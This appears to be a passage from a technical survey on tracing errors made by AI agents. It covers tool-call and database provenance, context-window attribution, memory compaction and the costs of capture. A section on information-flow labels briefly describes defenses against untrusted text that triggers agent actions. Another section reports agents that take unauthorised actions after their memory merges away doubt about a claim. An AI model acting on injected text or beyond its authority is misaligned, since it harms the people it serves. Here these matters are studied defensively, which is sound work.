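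In Souza and colleagues' code example, the model call happens inside a tool, which builds a prompt, sends it to a model and returns a result. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), which covers the same extension of PROV, also describes the "wasInformedBy" link for model calls made during a tool's execution. In the invoice agent, however, the model call comes first and requests the tool. PROV-AGENT's classes can express this order, but the developer has to make sure the software records which model call led to which tool call.

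The invoice tool probably returns an ordinary success message, so Flowcept would save that message as the tool's output. The new version of i2 exists only in the database, and the decorator doesn't capture it.

### Five queries about a 3D printer

Souza and colleagues' example is a workflow that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States are developing for a metal 3D printer, which builds parts layer by layer. After each layer, a physics simulation uses sensor data to predict the effects of different control decisions, and an analysis routine scores the options. An AI agent then chooses one with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The agent also receives its own previous decision, so a mistake at one layer can affect the next.

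The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development when the paper appeared. Souza and colleagues therefore demonstrated their queries on a workflow that mimics the planned one. They gave five:

| Query | What it retrieves |
|---|---|
| Q1 | Everything behind a decision, back to the first input |
| Q2 | The decision at layer 2, the scored options and the model's stated reasoning |
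| Q3 | The prompt and response behind a surprising decision |
| Q4 | The later steps that a decision influenced |
| Q5 | Where faulty data came from and where they spread |

Q5 combines backward and forward tracing. Suppose an engineer finds that the decision at layer 2 was faulty. Going backward, the query follows these links:

```
decision 2 <- agent tool 2
  agent tool 2 <- response 2 <- model call 2 <- prompt 2
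  agent tool 2 <- scores 2, control result 2
               <- evaluation 2, physics model 2
               <- sensor data 2 <- experiment setup
  agent tool 2 <- decision 1 <- agent tool 1 <- ...
```

The engineer then has to examine the stored value at each point the query returns and judge what, if anything, is wrong. If the sensor data contain an impossible temperature, the model may have made a sensible choice from bad input. If the data and scores look right but the model's response picks an option with a very poor score, the mistake probably occurred at the model call.

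A forward trace from decision 2 leads to agent tool 3, which takes that decision as an input and produces decision 3, and so on to the last layer. Every later decision uses the one before it, so the affected set includes all of them. Souza and colleagues mention workflows with up to thousands of iterations. For an error at layer 2, the trace would mark nearly the whole print as affected, even if the agent had recovered by layer 5 and the rest of the part was fine.

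None of the five queries detects an error by itself. Q3 and Q5 start from a decision that someone has already identified as wrong, and the other three start from a decision or layer that the user names.

The demonstration shows that the graph can hold the records these questions need. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they measured neither the accuracy of the recorded links nor the overhead of capture. Some other provenance systems have overhead figures. *HyProv* (2025), which covers scientific workflows and the infrastructure under them, measured an average of 0.06 processor cores for its processing components and about 1.46 GiB of memory under its heaviest test. These figures are encouraging for workflow provenance in general, but they give little indication of the overhead of saving every prompt and response.

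### Rebuilding links from ordinary logs

Flowcept's decorators have to be in place before the error. They also can't record which later steps used a tool's result, which Wang and colleagues include in a good tool-call record, because those steps haven't happened when the tool returns. *AgentTrails*, the prototype that rebuilds dependencies from a finished log, needs no changes to the agent and can analyze the whole run at once.

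Its rule for exact links is short. Let K(eⱼ) be the identifying strings that Wu and colleagues extract for an output eⱼ of call j, and let refs(argsᵢ) be the strings that the arguments of a later call i refer to. The program adds a link when the two sets overlap:

eⱼ → call i, if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

The condition j < i prevents a call from depending on a later one. Here is how the rule could apply to the second agent's morning, where h7 stands for the long random identifier of A's hold.

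| Call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read hold list | Today's date | Hold h7, customer A |
| 2. Read calendar | Today's date | Meeting at 10:00 |
| 3. Write summary | "One customer went on hold overnight" | Success |
| 4. Send email | Notice to A about hold h7 | Success |

The email's arguments contain h7, so the program links the email to the hold list. It correctly adds no link from the calendar. But it also misses the link from the hold list to the summary, because the agent paraphrased the information. Forward tracing from A's hold would therefore find the email but not the summary, which nobody has complained about.

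*AgentTrails* could still keep the summary as a candidate, since the word "hold" appears both in the result of call 1 and in the arguments of call 3. When a language model proposes changes to the graph, the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes, follow time order and fit the graph's format. These checks remove malformed links, but a false link from the calendar to the summary would pass all of them, so it matters that exact links, candidates and the model's changes stay distinguishable. Wu and colleagues don't ask a model to find the dependencies in a full log, because they found that this doesn't scale. They plan to search for likely candidates first and give the model only the ambiguous ones.

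The full evaluation, which starts from Wu and colleagues' 10 hand-annotated runs, is still pending. For tracing damage, the share of true links that the program finds will probably matter most, because people can inspect and dismiss a false link but have no reason to look for one the program missed.

Other projects use stricter rules. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) accepts only web addresses, full file paths, file names and two kinds of long identifier, and only when the string appears in exactly one tool output. This excludes common strings that would match by chance. But if the second agent had read the hold list twice, h7 would appear in two outputs and the rule would add no link. The paper describes its links as reuse of a value, which doesn't demonstrate a causal dependency.

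Some links can be read from records instead of guessed. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security risks in long-running agents, the software that runs the agent logs every write and read of the agent's stored state, so a write can be linked to a later read of the same item by checking the log. Similarly, *K-Dense BYOK* labels a link "observed" when a tool names the file it works on. Where such records exist, they are better evidence of a link than matching text.

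### Keeping what the model had read

To find out why the first agent chose 7,000, an investigator needs the text that the model received at that step. Zheng and Yang (2027) propose a database for such records in their vision paper, *TrajectoryDB*. They define a trajectory as the sequence of model requests, messages and tool executions produced during a task. The hierarchy is fixed: a session contains turns, a turn contains steps, and a step contains messages. A turn starts with a user's input and ends with the agent's reply, and each step is one request to the model plus whatever the agent then does. Zheng and Yang haven't built the database, but they use data from a public model service they run to show what makes the problem hard.

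Logs often lack the links that the hierarchy needs. Without a session identifier, a program can only infer from shared text which requests belong together. Requests in the same session can be days apart, so inactivity is not a reliable sign that a session has ended.

Storing the text also takes a lot of space, because each request to a model normally repeats the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text, saving all the requests of a 100-turn session takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of storage for 100 units of new text. Saving only what each turn adds would take much less space, but this works only if the earlier text never changes. Agents change it when they cut long tool results, edit earlier messages or replace old messages with summaries.

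Zheng and Yang report such changes in 80% of sessions. The share in their sample seems smaller, because 3,794 of the 5,951 sessions kept a single history throughout. The other sessions each split into several histories and account for over 80% of all histories, which may explain the 80% figure. Either way, a store that saves only additions would fail for a large part of the data.

Summaries can hide the origin of an error. Suppose the first agent had opened a PDF with the correct amount, 700, and its software later replaced the message containing the PDF with a summary that said 7,000. The prompt at the time of the update would contain only the wrong number. An investigator would have to find the step where the summary replaced the PDF and compare the two, which is possible only if the database kept the original. Zheng and Yang list this kind of reconstruction as a requirement.

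They also want provenance for judgments about a run. If a language model labels a step as a failure, the database should store the label with the evidence, the judging model and the criterion it applied. When any of these changes, people can find the labels they need to recheck.

### Joining the tool call to the transaction

Even a perfect trajectory doesn't connect the tool call in the agent's record to transaction T9 in the database's record. Saving the tool call's identifier together with the transaction's identifier connects them.

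*Transactions Make Debugging Easy* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2022) describes such a join for web applications. Its system, TROD, records the request that caused each transaction in one table and the rows each transaction read or changed in another. The paper's example is a bug in Moodle, an online education platform, where two simultaneous requests could each check that a user wasn't subscribed to a forum and then both add the subscription. The error appeared only later, when a third request listed the subscribers and found a duplicate. A single SQL query joining the two tables returns both original requests. In the prototype, tracing added less than 100 microseconds per request, an overhead that was negligible with PostgreSQL and under 15% with a faster in-memory database.

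For an AI agent, the tool-call identifier can take the place of the request identifier. The invoice tool could run these commands in PostgreSQL:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE invoices SET amount = 7000 WHERE id = 'i2';
INSERT INTO agent_calls (call_id, agent_id, txn_id)
VALUES ('c83', 'agent1', pg_current_xact_id());
COMMIT;
```

Both changes are in one transaction, so the database can't keep the new amount without the row that explains it. The function in the fourth line returns the current transaction's identifier, which PostgreSQL's *xid8funcs.c* makes available to ordinary users. The column should have the 64-bit type because PostgreSQL's 32-bit transaction identifier starts again after about 4 billion transactions, and in a busy database an old tool call could then match an unrelated transaction.

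Suppose a history table lists every version of each invoice with the transaction that wrote it. One query then goes from the wrong amount to the agent:

```
SELECT c.call_id, c.agent_id
FROM invoice_history h JOIN agent_calls c ON h.txn_id = c.txn_id
WHERE h.id = 'i2' AND h.amount = 7000;
```

The result is call c83 by agent1, even if ten agents share the same database account. With this row, the clerk who took A's phone call can trace the error from the email back to the prompt.

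| From | To | Where the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Email to A | Hold on A | Second agent's record |
| Hold on A | A's total | Credit service's record |
| A's total | i2 at 7,000, through warehouse row w2 | Database provenance |
| i2 at 7,000 | Transaction T9 | History of updates |
| T9 | Tool call c83 | `agent_calls` |
| c83 | Model call, response and prompt | First agent's record |

Forward tracing starts at c83, finds T9, and then finds every row that T9 changed, including any that the agent didn't mention in its arguments. (The links to the credit service and the email depend on identifiers surviving the move between systems, which they often don't.)

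An application can store the identifier in simpler ways. Keleher's *(Almost) Every table needs request_uuid* recommends adding a column to nearly every table for the identifier of the latest request that changed the row. The column is easy to add, but when a clerk corrects i2 to 700, the identifier of the clerk's request replaces the agent's, and the evidence of the agent's change is lost unless the database also keeps old versions. An application can instead write the identifier in a message to PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, the internal record of changes that the database uses for recovery. An article from Postgres Weekly lists audit metadata among the uses of such messages. Other software can read the messages along with the data changes but can't query them like a table.

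If the tool leaves out the shared identifier, the investigator may be unable to match the two records, even if both are complete. Comparing times, accounts and amounts might be enough for a single update at 16:02, but it won't be enough if two agents using the same account write 7,000 to the same invoice within a second of each other.

If the database doesn't keep transaction identifiers with its row versions, the investigator has to work out what changed from the tool call's arguments. This is possible for c83, whose arguments name i2 and the amount. But a call such as "add 10% to every overdue invoice" names no rows, and the set of overdue invoices may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If instead the agent's side kept no record of c83, the investigator can trace the change back to T9 and its SQL command, but not to the model call or the prompt.

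The graph also needs to record reads, because the second agent acted on the hold list as it stood at 09:14, and the credit service may since have replaced it. In *No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026), the database labels each result with the state it was read under, the operation that produced it, and whether it is complete. Completeness matters because a tool may return only the first page of a long result. In one of Zhang's tests, a model received 100 of 343 rows and reported a total of 100. Without a note that the result was incomplete, an exact record of those 100 rows would make the wrong answer look well supported.

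Zhang also compared systems that had access to a database's old versions with systems that didn't. The test questions were about corrected records. Some asked what the database had contained before the correction, and others asked what it contained now. On one dataset, two systems with access to the old versions answered 90% and 85% of the questions correctly. Of three systems with only the latest data, two answered none correctly, and the third answered 15% correctly, all about the current state.

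The join also cannot always match one tool call to one transaction. If an agent makes several calls in one transaction, T9 leads to all of them, and the tools would have to label each command separately to tell them apart. If an agent repeats a call after a timeout, one call may lead to two transactions. TROD assumes that an application keeps all its shared data in databases and changes them only through transactions, but many agents also write documents and send messages. The email to A has no transaction, so its tool can only save the mail service's message identifier, if there is one, beside its own identifier.

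## What a model's output depended on

When the nightly job totals the invoices, a program can work out from the query which rows went into each total. Nobody has a comparable rule for a language model. The second agent's email to A came from a calculation over billions of numbers, and outside software can't determine from that calculation which parts of the input mattered.

Software can record what the model had available. A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next output, such as its instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier messages. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, treat the model as a function:

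output = W(context, weights, randomness)

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Text can affect the output only if it was in the context or used in training. The safe default is therefore to link each output to everything in the context window. Ameur and colleagues call this the sound rule. Applying it requires only a log of the prompts, and they added it to mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, in about 140 lines of code.

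### Everything in the context window

The second agent read the hold list and the calendar, wrote the summary and then emailed A. Under the safe default, its outputs have these sources, in addition to the agent's instructions:

| Output | Linked to |
|---|---|
| Summary | Hold list, calendar |
| Email to A | Hold list, calendar, summary |

The link from the hold list to the summary is correct, and *AgentTrails* would have missed it because the agent paraphrased. The links from the calendar are probably spurious. If a meeting time in the calendar were wrong, forward tracing would mark the email as affected. If the agent had read thirty documents that morning, the trace would show the email as depending on all thirty. The outputs of each agent that reads the email or the summary are then linked to everything that agent read, and the affected set can grow until it is too large to be useful,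 a problem that operating-systems researchers call dependence explosion.

In return, the default misses very little. Ameur and colleagues proved that if an agent's sources are independent and its software follows the sound rule, no item outside a source's affected set contains information about that source. The proof goes through the items in the order they were created. An item outside the affected set has no parent inside it, because otherwise it would belong to the set too. Its context therefore contained only items that don't depend on the source, so the item doesn't depend on the source either. The guarantee doesn't cover a wrong value that also arrived by another route. If a colleague had also typed 7,000 in a chat, tracing forward from i2 would miss whatever came from the chat.

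Ameur and colleagues apply the rule to deletion. In their system, Linera, forgetting a message makes every memory derived from it unreadable. If each message has a probability p of being forgotten, a memory derived from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When p is 1%, a memory derived from four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, and one derived from a hundred has a 63% chance. In a test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. If 1% of the messages were wrong instead of forgotten, about the same shares of memories would be suspect.

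Developers can make the default more precise by putting less in the context window. If the software had started a fresh context containing only the hold list before the agent wrote to A, the calendar couldn't have affected the email. For a past run, an investigator has to narrow the links some other way. Ameur and colleagues also describe a rule that keeps only the three context items most similar to the output, but it can miss a source, since the model may have copied a detail from a fourth item.

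### Text that reproduces the answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) narrow down which sentences of a text a model's answer depended on by asking the model the same question with less of the text. A selection of sentences, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if the model gives the same or an equivalent answer from those sentences alone. When the wording differs, a language model judges whether the two answers are equivalent. The provenance is minimal if removing any single sentence from it changes the answer.

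A verifiable provenance is enough to produce the answer, like a witness in a database, but a program must run the model to test each candidate. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), removing one sentence at a time and asking again took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question.

Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, works in two phases:

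1. **Pruning.** BLIP cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. It tries the top block, then the top two, and so on. If roughly the top eight still don't reproduce the answer, it switches to a binary search for the number of blocks needed.
2. **Refinement.** Starting at the end of the remaining text, BLIP removes one sentence, then two, then four, doubling the number as long as the answer stays the same. After a failure it goes back to one. It repeats the whole pass until it can remove nothing more, so the result is always minimal.

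Working from the end leaves the start of the prompt unchanged, which saves money because model providers charge less for a beginning they have already processed.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on seven datasets. Five consist of questions about documents:

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Cost relative to the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 4.6% | 1.1 |
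| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA (medical texts) | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The other two consist of questions about tables, and the correct source rows for each question are known. BLIP's selection always included all of those rows, and for 96% to 100% of the questions it included no others. BLIP tests that each selection reproduces the answer before returning it, so all of them did.

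Asking the model for its sources is cheaper but much less reliable. Lin and colleagues gave three models a question, its answer and the text, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Averaged over the five document datasets, the sentences they picked failed to reproduce the answer in 35% of cases for gpt-4o-mini, 26% for gpt-4o and 47% for gemini-2-flash. The paper also describes the failure rate as "roughly half", which matches only the gemini-2-flash figure. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may identify their sources more reliably. BLIP's own results come mainly from gpt-4o-mini.

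A selection can pass BLIP's test without being what produced the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a paper was published, where a reference-list entry for another paper from the same year reproduces the answer without supporting it. They also point out that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone is a minimal provenance for the average, although the average is calculated from all five.

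In the invoice example, suppose the second agent had also read a support ticket that mentioned A's hold. The ticket alone might reproduce the email, and so might the hold list alone. The model could have used either or both. If BLIP returned the ticket and an investigator then dropped the link to the hold list, forward tracing from the bad write would no longer reach the email. BLIP can search for several minimal selections, and finding up to five raised the cost only from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the question, but the search doesn't guarantee finding them all. Its results can therefore suggest where to look first, but they can't clear a source. (Replaying the call without the suspect text tests something closer to cause.)

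Another limit of BLIP is that Lin and colleagues consider provenance meaningful only when the answer is right, while someone tracing an error usually starts from a wrong answer. I think BLIP could still help. If one sentence of an attached PDF is enough to make the model return 7,000, that sentence is worth checking, whether it contains a wrong amount or a correct one that the model misreads.

### Matching sentences to sources

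The software in *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) runs alongside the agent, receives a copy of each session and compares every output sentence with the documents the model had read, without running the model again. It uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

For each document, the program first looks for the stretch of words w with the highest score:

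score(w) = (average best match in w for each word of the sentence) × √(length of w)

It then computes the similarity between the whole sentence and the best-matching stretch in each document. It treats the document with the highest similarity as the source and uses that similarity as the document's weight. It assigns the remaining weight, 1 minus the similarity, to the model's internal knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

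That remainder doesn't measure how much information came from the model itself. A free paraphrase of the hold list would leave a larger remainder because it matches the list less closely, even if all its content came from the list.

The main test set has 71 sentences from a model's answers to 10 Chinese questions, with web pages as sources. An annotator, helped by a language model, labelled each sentence as coming mainly from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. Hou and colleagues then had three other models answer the same questions and scored the results against the existing labels. Their method found the right type of source for 66% to 79% of the sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence found it for only 41% to 57%, because a web page with thousands of sentences nearly always contains one that matches by chance.

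In longer sessions assembled from the same 10 cases, accuracy was only 55% to 63%. The method often confused the web page with the user's question, which naturally resembles the answer. For the email to A, the equivalent mistake would be to attribute the email to the accountant's instruction to notify customers on hold, rather than to the hold list. Attribution took about a second per turn in these sessions, so the method could quickly rank sources for a person to check. But it is too inaccurate to use for removing links from the record. It also has very little text to match when a tool call contains only "i2" and "7000".

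### Labels that travel with the data

Security researchers use information-flow control to keep secrets from leaking and to stop untrusted text from triggering actions. They label data when it arrives and carry the labels forward. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

One kind of label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data combines their lists. Suppose the hold list carries the label {clerk, first agent} and the calendar carries {office manager}. The model's next response then gets

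{clerk, first agent} ∪ {office manager} = {clerk, first agent, office manager}

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending an email that an untrusted person could have influenced. For tracing, such a label works like a condensed backward trace that identifies possible contributors, but not the records involved or the path the data took.

The labels accumulate because the response inherits the label of every message in the conversation. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this kind of rule, reading more data either leaves a session's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data has the label "everything". Coarse labels make this worse. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for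 agents that keeps one label for each file and adds it even when the shell opens the file without reading it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES-style labels with NeuroTaint, a tracker that looks for flows of meaning. In 140 scenarios where no data flowed to the action, the labels raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in 14 other scenarios with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and the labels in nine. This weakness would matter for the invoice example, because an accounting agent's documents mostly concern the same customers and amounts.

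FIDES can avoid some of the mixing by hiding data from the model. When a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and ordinary software fills in the content. The second agent's calls could look like this:

```
read_calendar()    -> #calendar_0
read_hold_list()   -> #hold_0
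send_email(to=#hold_0.contact, body=#hold_0.notice)
```

The email's address and text are now copied directly from the hold list, so a program can record exactly where each came from, as a database does. If the task requires understanding the hidden text, an isolated model can read it and return, for example, only yes or no.

As with a database filter, data can affect an action without being copied into it. If the agent sends a standard notice to each customer on the hold list, the list determines who gets the notice but doesn't supply its text. FIDES's formal guarantee doesn't cover such indirect flows. *SPA* (2026) covers them by giving every step inside a loop or conditional branch the label of the data that controls that loop or branch. Each notice would inherit the hold list's label.

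Kravchenko and colleagues have a temporary copy of the conversation read the risky data, so the main conversation's label doesn't change. The copy can return only a value from a fixed set, and the software then discards the copy. But the copy can still return a false value, such as "on hold" for a customer who isn't. A security policy may reasonably allow this, but a provenance record has to keep the link between the returned value and the risky data, or forward tracing will stop there.

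Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies the messages that influenced a response and then generates a new response from those messages alone. If the agent uses the new response, the other messages could have affected it only through the choice of which messages to keep.

### What summaries and memories leave out

Context compaction shortens a long history to fit within the context window, and one way to do this is to replace old messages with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever this step discards no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. Under the safe default, we treat the summary as derived from everything the model read to write it, and all later outputs as derived from the summary. If the software doesn't save the links between the summary and its sources, tracing back from a later output ends at the summary.

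The summary's text is a poor substitute for those links. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression tends to discard specific numbers and exceptions first. But some details survive. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets such as door codes in conversations and had a model write memories from those conversations. When they made the original messages unreadable but not the memories, an attacker could still recover 67 of 71 secrets. A wrong amount could likewise remain in an agent's memory after someone corrected the source.

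Agents that keep memories between sessions often merge them, and merging can also remove the reason to doubt a claim. Suppose a colleague writes in a chat that i2 "might be 7,000", and the agent's memory keeps only "i2 is 7,000". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) provides a benchmark for this error, which it calls authority collapse. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

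Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system that rebuilt the metadata of merged memories from a fixed list of fields. The system silently dropped any provenance field not on the list, including one that another team relied on. The developers now require merging to preserve this information, and they test for it automatically.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that the gap is widespread. It calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because merging turns many records with known sources into one summary without any. Of the 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 88 with auditing how agents had used it and 27 with any form of rollback. The survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive, but the imbalance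 is large. It also found that when someone corrects a fact, systems rarely re-examine the summaries derived from it.

Some newer designs keep the links. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that a program can recover exactly the recorded sources of a memory if every part of the memory cites an archived fact and the archive keeps each fact's source. This holds even if the memory misstates its sources. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a dependency graph to select earlier material instead of having a model rewrite it. On a coding benchmark, this used about half as much historical context as restoring everything, and the two models tested scored slightly higher. The graph took up at most about 19 KB per session.

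*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which earlier entries influenced each new memory and gives each link a weight. A memory is marked as suspect because of an outside source only if every link on the path between them is above a threshold. This keeps the suspect set small but can miss memories at the end of long chains. In one simulation, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each further link had 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, a memory five steps from a bad source would not be marked as suspect. For tracing damage, it would be safer to keep the weak links and use the weights only to decide what to check first.

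## How fine the record should be and what it costs

Keeping weak links makes the record larger, and so does tracking smaller units of data. Granularity is the size of the unit whose dependencies a system records, such as a whole table, a row or a single cell. A coarse record takes few resources to write but marks a lot of correct data as suspect.

Suppose the accounting table now holds a million invoices, 100 for each of 10,000 customers. The nightly job still computes one total per customer, and one invoice is wrong.

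| Unit | Links stored per night | Totals under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 1 | 10,000 |
| Block of 100 customers | 100 | 100 |
| Row | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With table-level provenance, staff would have to check 10,000 totals to find the wrong one, which would take 167 hours at a minute each. Block-level provenance would cut this to less than two hours, and row-level provenance would lead them straight to the wrong total. Each link needs two 8-byte identifiers, so a million links a night take up 16 MB, or 5.84 GB a year. That is little storage for one job, but a company with a thousand such jobs would need nearly 6 TB a year.

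A row-level record is sometimes finer than necessary. With k equal blocks of customers, the record needs k links, and one wrong invoice makes 10,000/k totals suspect. If each block is a single customer, the links take 160 KB a night, and the trace still finds just one total. The million row-level links add nothing here because each total depends on all 100 of the customer's invoices. They would help if the job skipped some invoices, such as disputed ones. An error in a skipped invoice leaves the total correct, and only the row-level record would show this.

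Blocks also have to match the way the job groups the data. Suppose the database divides the invoices into 100 blocks by arrival date, and each customer's invoices are spread at random over the year. The number of customers with at least one invoice in a given block is then about

10,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6,340

and one wrong invoice would put all of their totals under suspicion.

A provenance record can also track units smaller than a row. If each invoice has a due date and the agent enters a wrong one, row-level provenance marks the customer's total as affected, although the total doesn't use due dates. Cell-level provenance avoids this by linking each total to the amounts and customer names behind it, which doubles the number of links. Keeping the row-level links and adding column-level links takes less storage. The column-level links, which a program can read from the query, show that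 the total uses the amount and customer columns. Together, the row-level and column-level links identify the same cells as cell-level provenance if the query uses the same columns for every row. They are less exact when a query takes the amount from one column for domestic customers and from another for foreign ones.

### During the job or afterwards

A database can record links while a query runs or work them out when someone asks. *Smoke* (Psallidas and Wu, 2018) calls these approaches eager and lazy. Cui and Widom's tracing queries and the reenactment of past transactions are both lazy. Neither slows the original query, but both need the old data to still exist.

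The lazy approach doesn't work for a language model's output, because running the same prompt again may produce a different output. Zhang cites a report that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, and concludes that an audit must rely on logged outputs.

Smoke is an in-memory database engine that captures row-level lineage eagerly. It numbers the rows of each table and stores lists of row numbers. For the original three invoices and two totals, the lists would be:

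```
backward:  total 1 (A) -> [1, 2]    total 2 (B) -> [3]
forward:   [1, 1, 2]
```

The forward list has one entry per invoice. Its second entry is 1 because i2 went into total 1. The engine already builds a lookup table of customers to group the invoices, so Smoke adds the row numbers to that table instead of building another. A step that only drops columns needs no list, since each output row comes from the input row in the same position.

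Psallidas and Wu ran these tests on a laptop, with all the data in memory:

| Workload | Extra run time |
|---|---|
| Grouping, with links written during the query | 70% on average |
| Grouping, with links completed after the query | 120% on average |
| Grouping, with links written during the query and group sizes known beforehand | 30% on average |
| Join of two tables on a key | 41% on average |
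| Four queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries | At most 22% |

The overhead was highest for single operations on very narrow rows, which Psallidas and Wu chose to show the worst case. Much of it came from enlarging the lists as they filled up, so knowing the group sizes in advance reduced it. A nightly job could probably estimate them from the previous night's run. Completing the links after the query gives users their results sooner but takes longer overall.

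Where the engine writes the links also affects its speed. When Psallidas and Wu sent them to a separate storage system, grouping became up to 250 times slower.

Recording takes extra run time but makes tracing fast. In a table of 10 million rows and 5,000 groups, Smoke usually found the rows behind a total in about a millisecond. This was up to 100,000 times faster than the lazy approach of scanning the table for small groups, but the scan could be faster for groups that made up a large share of the table.

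If people's questions can be predicted, an engine can organize the links to answer them faster. In one test, Smoke sorted the links by two text columns while capturing them. This raised the extra run time from 22% to 165%, but later queries that filtered on those columns took less than 150 milliseconds. A company that expects to trace agents' errors could sort the links by the account that wrote each row.

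### Large jobs and compressed links

Spark divides large data jobs among many machines. In 2015, researchers built row-level capture into it and tested it on 16 machines. With capture on, counting the words in a dataset took at most 1.3 times as long as in ordinary Spark for datasets under 100 GB, and at most 1.67 times as long for larger ones. An older tool that wrote its links to a separate MySQL database took 29 times as long on a 50 GB dataset. This fits with what Psallidas and Wu found.

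The links usually took up at most 30% of the input's size, but about 50% for word counts on datasets above 90 GB. The share is similar in the invoice example, where the 16 MB of links equal 16% of the data if each invoice takes 100 bytes.

The researchers limited overhead by recording links only at the points where a job reads or regroups data. To see what happened between two such points, an investigator reruns the operations in between on the records concerned. They also used a single identifier for each group of inputs, which saves space but slows tracing because the program has to unpack the groups. On 1 TB of data, tracing one result back took a few seconds through a join and 25 to 55 seconds through a grouping.

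Sometimes compression loses no information and tracing stays fast. If the invoices are sorted by customer, the sources of each total are consecutive rows, and the database can store just the first and last row numbers for each total. For 10,000 totals this takes 160 KB instead of 16 MB. Sorting by date would break up these ranges and lose most of the saving.

### Why percentages can mislead

Capturing an agent's tool calls usually adds a much smaller percentage, mainly because a call takes far longer than the processing of one row. Flowcept, the software behind PROV-AGENT, records nothing finer than a task. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) measured its overhead on Summit, a supercomputer in the United States. The extra run time was close to zero in most tests. It reached 1.7% in the hardest one, where 1,679 workers ran 100,000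 tasks of one second each. (The tasks only waited, so that the researchers could control their length.)

Flowcept achieves this partly by collecting records in memory and sending them in batches. Larger batches reduce network traffic but take longer to reach the database, and a crash before they arrive could presumably lose the records of the most recent steps.

The percentage overhead is lower for longer tasks. In tests on cloud servers, *ProvLight* (2023) reports an overhead of 0.24% for half-second tasks and 0.11% for five-second tasks. For ProvLake, an older tool, the figures were 1.71% and 0.26%.

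The difference is extreme for NovaFabric, software that records complete runs of AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports a fixed overhead of 4.56 seconds per process, plus 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds for each call it intercepts. This would add about 5 seconds, or 0.14%, to an hour-long run with 1,000 calls, but would make a one-second command take more than five times as long. An earlier paper on the same software, *NovaFabric* (2026), argues for reporting seconds per process because a percentage mostly reflects the chosen workload. It also acknowledges that capture isn't yet complete, and a low overhead is less impressive if some events are missing.

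Developers can reduce part of the fixed overhead. By default, NovaFabric loads every supported library at the start so that it can intercept calls to them. Loading OpenAI's library takes about 0.7 seconds, even if the agent never uses it. A setting that makes NovaFabric wait until the agent loads a library itself cut one workload's time from 2.07 seconds to 0.46.

### Storing what an agent read

An agent's prompts and tool results take up far more space than row-level links. Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk after a task. (A framework is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its history.) Each agent had to answer five questions about ten documents, 600 KB of text in all. Four of the frameworks show the range:

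| Framework | Left on disk per task | Times the average piece of content was stored | Model's conversation history recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | Exactly |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | Exactly |
| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | No |
| SmolAgents | 0 | – | No |

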